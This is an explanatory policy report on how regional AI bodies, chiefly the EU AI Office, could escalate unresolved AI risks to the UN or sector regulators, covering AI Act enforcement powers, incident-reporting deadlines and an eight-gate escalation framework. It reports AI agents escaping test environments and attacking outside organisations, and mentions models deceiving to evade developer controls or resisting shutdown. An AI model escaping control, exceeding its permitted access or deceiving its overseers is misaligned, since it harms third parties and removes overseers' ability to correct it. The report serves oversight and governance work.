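# Escalating unresolved AI risks from regional bodies to the United Nations and sector regulators

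## What escalation means and who would be involved

Escalation, in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), means moving a risk from one public body to another with wider membership, authority or expertise. Regional AI bodies govern AI for several states in one region. The best known is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can perform many different tasks) under the AI Act, adopted by the European Union (EU) in 2024. When a regional body finds a risk that it lacks the power, reach or information to resolve, it might turn to the United Nations (UN) or to a sector regulator, which oversees a single field such as finance or nuclear energy.

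In a hypothetical case, evaluators at the AI Office test a new model and find that it can break into the control systems of power grids with little human help. A company outside the EU built the model and runs it on servers in its home state. The Office asks the company to remove the capability, and the company declines. The Office then approaches the home government, which replies that the company has broken no domestic law. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It could therefore shut the model out of the European market, but it could not switch off servers abroad, and an attacker in a third country could go on using the model against European grids.

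Canada faced a milder version of this problem in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic claimed that its forthcoming Mythos model could quickly detect long-hidden security flaws. Narcity's *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks* reports that the Bank of Canada discussed the model with the finance department and the large Canadian banks, its governor spoke to the chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the country's AI minister met the company. The governor called these "early discussions". These steps were sensible, but they depended on personal contacts and on an International Monetary Fund meeting that happened to fall in the same week.

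### Notification and referral

An unresolved risk is one that remains serious after the regional body has used its powers, or that lies outside those powers. The regional body can escalate it in two ways. Notification means telling another body about the risk while keeping responsibility for it. Referral means asking another body to decide or act.

Sharing information with another body and referring a decision to it differ in who must act afterwards. Suppose that the AI Office sends its findings on the power-grid model to a UN body for information. The Office must still manage the risk, and the UN body has to do only what its own rules require. If the Office instead asks that body to decide whether states should make a joint demand of the developer's home government, the decision rests with the UN body. The Office still keeps its duties inside the European market, where it may need to restrict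 the model while it waits. A referral can also fail if the recipient declines it or does not answer, because each institution can then claim that the other is responsible for the risk. One protection against this is a duty to act or explain, which requires a recipient to follow a recommendation or give reasons for not doing so.

A regional body can send a notification on limited evidence, because it is asking little of the recipient. When it makes a referral, it is asking the recipient to make a decision, perhaps an unpopular one, so it needs a case strong enough to support that decision.

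*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) defines escalation differently. Its framework sorts AI incidents by the international response they need. An incident counts as "escalate" if it requires international coordination and as "alert" if it warrants shared information or help with capacity; the framework discards the rest. In a test on ten incidents, it classed five as "escalate", including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign, and two as "alert", including an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The "alert" category is close to notification, while "escalate" is narrower than escalation as defined above. It also does not specify who is in charge afterwards, because states can coordinate while each keeps its own responsibility.

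### Two meanings of systemic risk

The risks most likely to need escalation are systemic, a word that AI law and finance use differently. The definition in the AI Act stands in point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, in wording that predates the amendments of July 2026. It has several parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
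- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the products and services that others build on it.

The European Union's *Recital 110*, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, gives examples of systemic risk such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the dissemination of illegal or false content. The list is broad, but the definition of systemic risk has two limits that matter for escalation. It is tied to effects on the EU market, so a danger that falls wholly on people elsewhere does not obviously qualify. It also depends on how a model compares with the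 most advanced current models, so a model could fall outside the definition once newer rivals overtake it, even if it can still do everything that made it dangerous.

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that failure will spread through connected institutions, whatever caused the first failure. When one bank defaults, its lenders take losses, depositors grow nervous about similar banks, and soon firms with no part in the original mistake cannot borrow. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reported that regulators had flagged AI as a threat to stability, including the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors the global financial system. Their concerns were stretched valuations, rising borrowing by retail investors and cyber vulnerabilities. Because of the high valuations and borrowing, a fall in AI companies'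 share prices could do great damage even if no model had shown a dangerous capability.

The two meanings can therefore give opposite answers about the same event. If many banks rely on one modest model for credit decisions and it errs in the same direction at all of them, a financial regulator would see a systemic risk, but the AI Act's definition would not apply because the model lacks high-impact capabilities. If a frontier model helps someone make a pathogen, the AI Act's definition would apply and the financial regulator's would not. Two authorities that both use the term "systemic risk" could therefore each conclude that the matter belongs to the other. A broader definition, under which a risk is systemic if its effects can spread widely through a market or a society, covers both cases. Escalation needs this definition because the receiving body (the UN organ or sector regulator to which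 the risk is escalated) may use neither of the narrower ones.

### Why a risk may stay unresolved

Four obstacles can leave a regional body with a risk on its hands, and they often come together.

The law may not cover the risk. AI-guided weapons are one example, since the AI Act excludes military uses. Real Instituto Elcano's *Risk without borders* notes that this is because defence belongs to the member states. Whether the Act covers models still in testing is disputed. In the summer of 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and attacked outside organisations. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some legal experts hold that the Act does not cover models at that stage. A Commission official replied that the rules do apply once a model leaves the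 test environment and affects the EU market. Each side can cite the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they reach the market, yet Recital 110 states that systemic risks can arise along a model's entire lifecycle. Punto Informatico expects that the Commission's broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes with the companies.

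A developer may also refuse to comply. A company with no staff or assets in the EU could ignore a fine and keep its model online. OpenAI and Anthropic have not refused, and both answered the Commission's questions. But a regional body that wants compliance from a foreign developer may also have to negotiate with that developer's government. In early December 2026, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that the Commission might open formal investigations that month or in January. It added that this could increase tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

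Regional bodies can also lack information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had no overall view of them and had learned of some from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar imbalance, in which developers are almost alone in seeing the early signs of most kinds of incident but have the least institutional incentive to report them, while the people who could judge the resulting harm cannot see what triggered it. Full disclosure by developers would not close the gap. One case that Gomez and colleagues studied, a cluster of Russian influence operations, came to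 light through national intelligence, investigative journalism and media audits, and no amount of data from AI systems would have revealed the pattern. Another government or regulator may hold the missing information, so escalation is a way to obtain information as well as pass it on.

The last obstacle is that some remedies work only if other regions adopt them too. If one region bans a model whose files anyone may download, its residents can still get them from a server in another region. The incidents of summer 2026 also crossed borders. Punto Informatico lists European, Australian and American websites among the targets. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, argued that greater openness about serious incidents and near misses would help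 countries learn from one another. A region that publishes what it knows gains that benefit only if other regions publish too.

What the regional body asks for should depend on the obstacle it faces. If it lacks facts, a notification that requests information in return may be enough. If it lacks the legal authority to act, it needs to refer the matter to a body that has that authority. A developer's refusal is harder for the UN to overcome, because the UN does not license AI companies and cannot fine them, but it could put pressure on the developer's home state. In the power-grid case, the AI Office would need that pressure and would also need other regions to close their markets to the model.

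### The levels, and the missing link between them

Five kinds of actor would take part. The developer builds the model and usually notices problems first. Under the AI Act, a developer that places a model on the market is a "provider". A national authority enforces the rules within one state, as the market surveillance authorities of EU member states do for AI systems. A regional AI body acts for several states. The EU's is the AI Office, which is legally the Commission itself. A sector regulator oversees AI in a particular field. In finance, PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published twelve recommended practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. The UN has the widest membership, with 193 states, and its bodies range from expert panels to the Security Council.

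These levels do not form a chain of command. The FSB has no authority over the AI Office, and its practices are not binding. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* described the June draft as "non-binding". The FSB is therefore a "regulator" only in a loose sense. Sector oversight also exists within states and regions, so a risk might pass from the AI Office to a European banking supervisor before going to a higher level.

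The lower part of the escalation route already exists in law. Providers must report serious incidents, which the AI Act defines mainly by harm that has already occurred, and Virkkunen has confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic reported theirs. As of early December 2026, there is no standing pathway from a regional body to a global sector regulator or the UN with rules on who must report an AI risk, who must receive the report and what happens next.

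The proposals of autumn 2026 support this, since their backers were still asking for the basic institutions. In Barbados, Guterres called protections against AI risks fragmented and urged states to "begin discussions" on a common framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him setting a one-year deadline and asking for "independent and credible oversight". Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board that would evaluate AI models before release. In September it had not yet been launched or announced, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, and in late November campaigners were still urging EU leaders to support the idea. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes their letter and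 relays a Financial Times report that the EU was pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

Proposals to connect regional bodies to the UN predate these incidents. In *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023) argued that any UN-led system should have mechanisms for consulting regional organisations such as the EU, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. They wanted global and regional rules to fit together, and worried that regional bodies might oppose a global scheme if they were not consulted. Such consultation would help to build an escalation pathway, but it would not establish whom an official in Brussels should contact about a dangerous model.

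### Why finance and nuclear governance serve as models

Finance and nuclear energy already have links between regional and global bodies. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) reaches authorities outside its membership through Regional Consultative Groups, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, named it as the model for an AI board. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, inspects civil nuclear material alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can report a breach of safeguards to the UN Security Council. A 1986 treaty also covers early notification of nuclear accidents. Public health and aviation have reporting systems as well, and Gomez and colleagues borrow from both.

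The resemblance has limits. The Financial Stability Board depends on others to carry out its recommendations. In *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026), on cross-border payments, the board tied further progress to implementation by individual jurisdictions. Nuclear oversight has a firmer legal basis, but nuclear material is easier to monitor than AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its storage, whereas anyone who holds an AI model's files can copy them in an afternoon. The United Nations (2024) white paper on AI governance looked to civil aviation, shipping and nuclear energy for lessons on auditing and monitoring, but similarly cautioned that AI systems are decentralised in a way that those fields are not.

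## What a regional body can do before it hands a risk over

Before the EU treats a risk as unresolved, it can use its own powers. Its powers over general-purpose AI models are mostly in Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act, and they follow a rough order. The AI Office learns of a danger, questions the developer, tests the model and demands changes. If the developer refuses to make them, the Commission can bar the model from the EU market or impose a fine. The Commission may skip stages, but a ban would be hard to defend in court if it had neither questioned the developer nor tested the model.

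### How the AI Office learns of a risk

The first report of a serious incident is supposed to come from the developer. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act obliges the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 to help providers show that they comply with the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, the time allowed for a first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

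| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

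These deadlines cover only companies that signed the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), and X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026. The Act still applies to Meta's models, but the Commission would have to argue in each case over what "undue delay" means. In the power-grid example, no company would have to file a report, because the model has not yet harmed anyone.

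Commission officials said on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission therefore knew of the incidents by then, two days before it could enforce the rules on them.

If a developer gives no warning, one may come from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise the AI Office. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. The implementing rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* also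 require a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60, to vote for it.

An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. After informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter. The alert can also stall earlier, inside the panel. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, objected that member states had secured national quotas, with at least one expert from each country and 80% of the seats for Europeans. He doubted that the smallest states could each supply a specialist in advanced models, but noted that the Commission could leave a national seat unfilled if no candidate was good enough. The panel, appointed after he wrote, includes Yoshua Bengio, so the quotas did not keep out every leading scientist, though they may still leave the panel short of people who have tested frontier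 models themselves.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes narrower routes for outsiders. Engineers and contractors can report a model developer anonymously through a secure inbox. A company that builds products on someone else's model can file a formal complaint that the provider has broken its obligations. The general public also has a complaints tool, but it does not cover model providers' duties, so a citizen cannot use it to complain about a developer's safety work.

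### Questions and tests

Once it suspects a problem, the Commission can use Article 91 to ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers, so he is well placed to know. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them, so the date of 29 August in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* cannot be right for the first batch. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies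 got questions on safety and about twenty on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. Chinese firms were among the recipients.

It is less clear how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls them "formal, legally binding requests" and notes that the Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring one. But according to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information". For the AI systems that the Office supervises directly, the Act distinguishes between simple requests and requests by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request as long as it does not mislead the Office, while a request by formal decision carries heavier penalties. If the same distinction holds for models, a developer could have declined the August letters and forced the Office to start again with a formal decision.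 Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the form of the later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public in October.

Those later requests show how slow this step can be even when companies cooperate. Both firms had voluntarily handed over documents after the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found them insufficient and asked again, but it relies on a single news report that the outlet had not verified. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had hit European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November. That was nearly twenty weeks after the attack on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face began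 on 9 July.

Enforcement could take longer against a less cooperative company. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identifies claims of trade secrecy as an obstacle, because the Act protects legitimate secrets and the Office must work out which claims are legitimate. It also describes firms that split development and sales between separate companies to obscure which is the provider. That tactic should work less well than claiming trade secrecy, since the Act defines a provider by who actually controls the model.

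If the answers do not settle the matter, Article 92 allows the Commission to test the model after consulting the AI Board. It can do so to judge compliance when the information it holds is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It may bring in independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. In the power-grid example, this testing would produce the evidence.

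Before August the Commission could not require developers to give it access to their models, so it depended on their goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered access to a model built for cybersecurity, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Only the British AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly. Under the law, the Commission no longer has to wait for an offer, but it still needs people and equipment. It is building its own secure test environments, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Virkkunen has said that models have become so advanced that evaluating them takes rare expertise and a lot of time. A regulator with access to a dangerous model also becomes a target for anyone who wants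 to steal it, and in May the Commission's spokesman gave no specifics on how it would protect such access.

### Orders and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This leaves it unclear whether the risk should still be escalated, because it may be under control in Europe while the same model runs elsewhere without the changes.

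On 11 September 2026 Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the Commission, said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in connection with particular incidents. The Commission has never ordered a recall of a general-purpose model, and if it did, it would face lawsuits and pressure from European businesses that had built products on the model. A market ban is also the Commission's last threat, because a foreign developer has little more to lose in the EU once its model has left the market.

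Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, refusing to supply information or give access to the model, or failing to carry out measures the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, as happened with earlier EU digital laws. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

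Politics can also slow this step. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, argued that the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. Four months into enforcement, the Commission said that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Formal proceedings were still in preparation. The Commission had therefore used only the early steps of its procedure in these cases and could not yet claim to have exhausted its powers.

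### Where the powers end

Some risks fall outside these powers, and the Commission could take those to another body without first trying its own measures. The hardest case is models that a developer is still testing, where the limit of the powers is disputed. The Act's research exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Under the Commission's position on escaped models, the Office cannot act until a model has escaped.

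People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The companies could reply that an exemption for research means little if the duties in Article 55 apply to research anyway. No court has decided the point, but the Commission's case looks stronger against a developer that already sells such models in Europe than against one that has released nothing there yet.

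A developer may also keep a finished model for its own use. Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as being on the market when its provider builds it into a product and sells that product. The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could therefore use its most capable model for its own research and have few obligations to the AI Office, even though someone could steal the model or it could escape the company's control.

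The same problem arises if a company never offers a model in Europe. The Act applies to foreign providers that place models on the EU market, and to foreign providers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. The second rule stops a company from avoiding the Act by serving European customers through an office abroad. It was not written for attacks, and it probably would not bring a developer under EU law because a criminal in a third country used the developer's model to attack a Dutch power station. Even if a court decided otherwise, the Commission could not withdraw the model from the EU market, because it was never offered there.

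According to the copy of the Act kept by ETO, an American observatory of technology policy, the military exclusion covers AI systems only "where and in so far" as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It applies whether the user is a ministry or a private company. A model on general sale therefore stays under the AI Office even if an army also buys it. But the Office has no authority over the army's version, and might never learn of a dangerous capability revealed by the army's use.

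The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk, so the AI Office can question their developers and test the models. It can also order a recall, but in practice that would not reach copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded.

Providers that placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Until then, the Office may find a serious weakness in a widely used older model but have no breach on which to base a fine.

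### What the Commission may pass on

The Act encourages international cooperation but gives little detail on how it should work. Under Article 66, the AI Board contributes to cooperation with foreign authorities and international organisations and advises the Commission on international matters. The Act does not require the Commission to warn a body outside the EU about a dangerous model, nor does it specify which body the Commission would warn.

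Article 78, on confidentiality, requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests in any information it obtains while enforcing the Act. This would include most of what a developer sends in reply to a request. Paragraph 5, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, permits exchanges of confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if they have an arrangement with the Commission or a member state that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The paragraph does not mention international organisations.

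On its plain wording, the paragraph allows the Commission to send a confidential file to a foreign regulator if the right agreement is in place, but it does not authorise sending the file to the UN. It does not clearly cover the FSB either, which is not a country's regulator. The number of government bodies that qualify may also be small. The British AI Security Institute has more experience of testing frontier models than almost any other public body, but a developer could object that it does not qualify because it is a research organisation without regulatory powers.

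Two arguments support a wider reading. The first is that, under paragraph 4, the confidentiality rules do not affect the Commission's rights and obligations on "the exchange of information and the dissemination of warnings", including in cross-border cooperation. This protects channels that already exist in law, but does not obviously create a new one to the UN. The second is that Article 35 of the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019 allows exchanges with international organisations under agreements that include confidentiality rules. The regulation applies to AI systems, but its use for general-purpose models is less certain. An agreement between the EU and a UN body could settle the question, and would be a safer basis for sharing information than either argument.

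Without such an agreement, the Commission can still send a warning that contains no secrets. In the power-grid example, it could tell a UN body which model it had tested, what kind of equipment the model could attack and what it had asked the developer to do. It would leave out the developer's documents and the details of the attack, which it should keep from wide circulation in any case. That is enough for a notification, but in a referral the receiving body will want to see the evidence and the company will want to contest it. The Commission could ask the developer to consent to disclosure, but a developer that has already refused to change its model has little reason to agree.

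### The Council of Europe, the African Union and ASEAN

Other regional organisations have far fewer powers to use before they escalate a risk. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it binds only those that ratify it.

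The treaty's Conference of the Parties, made up of the governments that have joined, can discuss how to interpret the treaty, hold public hearings, help settle disputes and receive each party's reports on what it has done. It cannot inspect a company, test a model or order a withdrawal, and each party must set up its own oversight. The treaty's most useful provision for escalation is Article 25, under which parties are to exchange relevant information about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article expressly includes risks that arise in research, where the AI Act's reach is disputed. However, parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence entirely.

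The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy recommends that the Union's 55 member states write laws, build expertise and coordinate their positions, but it gives the African Union Commission no authority to demand documents from a developer or remove a model from sale. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) relies on a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics, which its ministers issued in February 2024 and which mainly addresses companies that design and use AI. Neither organisation can investigate a developer, but each can gather concerns from its members and present them to the UN as a common position.

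An African or Southeast Asian government that suspected a dangerous model would therefore have to investigate with its own national authorities or get evidence from elsewhere, such as the AI Office. One paragraph of Article 78 would let the Commission share a file with a regulator in Kenya or Singapore if a confidentiality arrangement were in place, but it does not cover the African Union or ASEAN's secretariat, because both are international organisations.

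## How to decide which risks to pass upward

The AI Act does not tell the Commission when to warn a body outside the EU, so officials would have to decide case by case. They could instead set a trigger, which is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires or permits escalation. If they set it too low, the receiving body gets more reports than it can read and begins to ignore them, but if they set it too high, the warning arrives after the damage has happened.

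Gomez and colleagues have proposed the most detailed set of escalation triggers for AI, which they drew from the AI Act, the EU's code of practice, Californian law and the incident rules of other industries. They would escalate a case internationally only when one country cannot handle it alone because harm has already occurred in several countries, stopping the harm requires action abroad, or permanent damage in one country has consequences for others.

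### The eight gates

Assessors take an incident through eight questions, or gates, until an answer leads to one of three outcomes: escalate, alert or discard.

| Gate | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | Continue | Discard |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Does an immediate trigger apply? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | Assess the group together | Assess it alone |
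| 5 | Is there harm of a recognised kind, and is it severe? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6 | Does its spread call for international coordination? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Continue |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8 | Has a near miss exposed a danger elsewhere? | Alert | Discard |

The first two gates remove very few incidents. Assessors discard an incident only if they are fairly confident that AI played no part, and they keep doubtful cases while they look for better evidence. Every field is in scope, including defence, although Gomez and colleagues accept that military channels would handle defence incidents in practice.

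Any of three findings triggers immediate escalation: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and the theft isn't confirmed to be contained; or a developer can't confirm that it can correct or shut down its own system. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that in such cases there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from cause to harm. For example, a developer may know that its weights were stolen, but it won't see what the thief does with them.

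If none of these applies, assessors look for earlier incidents with the same root cause. They look back about 30 days for a technical cause, such as a shared model or dataset, and about 60 days for a shared pattern of use, such as companion chatbots that engage people in the same way. For a behaviour that appears in unrelated models, they look back about 90 days, because reports from separate companies take longer to accumulate. Assessors then judge the related incidents by their combined harm. A single company can reliably search for related incidents only when the cause is technical. The other searches need a central body with data from many companies.

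Assessors give separate severity scores, from 1 to 5, for physical, financial and environmental harm and for harm to privacy or democratic norms. A score of 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any one category leads to escalation.

Assessors also escalate lesser harm if it is confirmed in two countries. If only one country has suffered harm but it is still spreading, they trace its path, which may run through products built on the same model, people who copy the capability, or AI systems that interact with one another. They escalate the harm if the path crosses a border and containment requires action abroad. If the path crosses a border but containment does not require action abroad, they escalate only irreversible harm and send an alert about the rest.

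Harm that has stopped spreading may still be permanent, so assessors consider how far it can be reversed in four layers: whether anyone can halt the process, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can restore the model and its data, and whether society can recover what it lost, such as trust in elections. For each layer they estimate D, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). They start with the highest value consistent with the evidence. This follows an argument from environmental economics that keeping options open is valuable when damage may be permanent and information is still arriving. A low rating given too early can close off those options. Gomez and colleagues apply the layers to a Russian disinformation network that publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Chatbots have repeated some of its claims as fact.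 Developers can block individual sources, but no single company controls all the models that have absorbed the material, and removing it would require coordinated retraining across the industry.

The last gate is for near misses. Assessors send an alert if the averted harm would have scored at least 4 and the same weakness could exist at other developers or in other countries.

Taken literally, the rule on spread is too loose. If a chatbot gives slightly wrong tax advice in France and Spain, it has caused confirmed harm in two countries, and assessors would have to escalate the case however small the losses. The framework also leaves a gap for regional bodies, because Gomez and colleagues treat a lack of legal power over a foreign developer as grounds for an alert only. The AI Office lacks this power in the power-grid example. An alert might bring it technical help, but it needs a decision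 by other governments.

### How the framework performed

Gomez and colleagues took their ten documented incidents through the gates, then varied the facts to see when the outcome would change. They escalated five incidents, assigned alerts to two and discarded three, including an alleged plot involving the poison ricin. The ricin case was discarded because the immediate trigger for chemical and biological weapons requires expert-level help from the model, and a chatbot that repeats what a library book contains does not provide it. This distinction is reasonable but hard to apply quickly, because an assessor would need to read the conversation and the developer holds the record. Police could still investigate a plot that assessors had decided was not an international matter.

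The test is weak evidence that the framework would work. The people who wrote the rules also applied them, by discussing each case. Because they picked the incidents to cover a range of types, the fact that half led to escalation doesn't indicate how many incidents would reach an international body in a normal year. Other assessors might reach different answers. Gomez and colleagues attribute two of the escalations to severity, although their own rule requires a score of 4 in a single category and neither incident had one. The exercise was more useful for finding faults in existing laws.

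### Waiting for confirmed harm

The first fault is that reporting often starts only after someone has been hurt, as under the AI Act and, for most kinds of incident, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). A developer whose model weights are stolen may not have to report the theft until the thief uses them, and by then it can be too late to contain it. The EU's code of practice partly corrects this by requiring its signatories to report the theft itself.

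Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

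- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Gomez and colleagues are right that only the last of these requires no harm, but they cite the wrong part of the law. They rely on SB 53's whistleblower protections in the Labor Code, where the definition also covers stolen weights that lead to property damage. The reporting duty is in the Business and Professions Code, and its definition leaves property out. If criminals used stolen weights to empty bank accounts, the theft of the weights would not count under the first heading, so the gap is wider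 than Gomez and colleagues suggest.

In another passage, Gomez and colleagues overstate how much harm SB 53 requires. They place a single death "far below SB 53's minimums", meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Those minimums are part of the definition of catastrophic risk and do not apply to stolen weights or loss of control. Gomez and colleagues note elsewhere that one injury is enough in those cases.

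Escalation depends as much on who receives these reports as on what triggers them. California's attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The statute does not mention foreign regulators or international organisations, so a warning about a Californian model could go no further than the federal government.

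### Patterns, legal wording and standing conditions

Existing rules also tend to apply to incidents one at a time. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of damage "arising from a single incident", and the AI Act has no working method for adding up related events. This matters most for manipulation and psychological harm, where each case may look minor. It also matters for errors in a credit model that many banks share, because each bank may see only a small problem.

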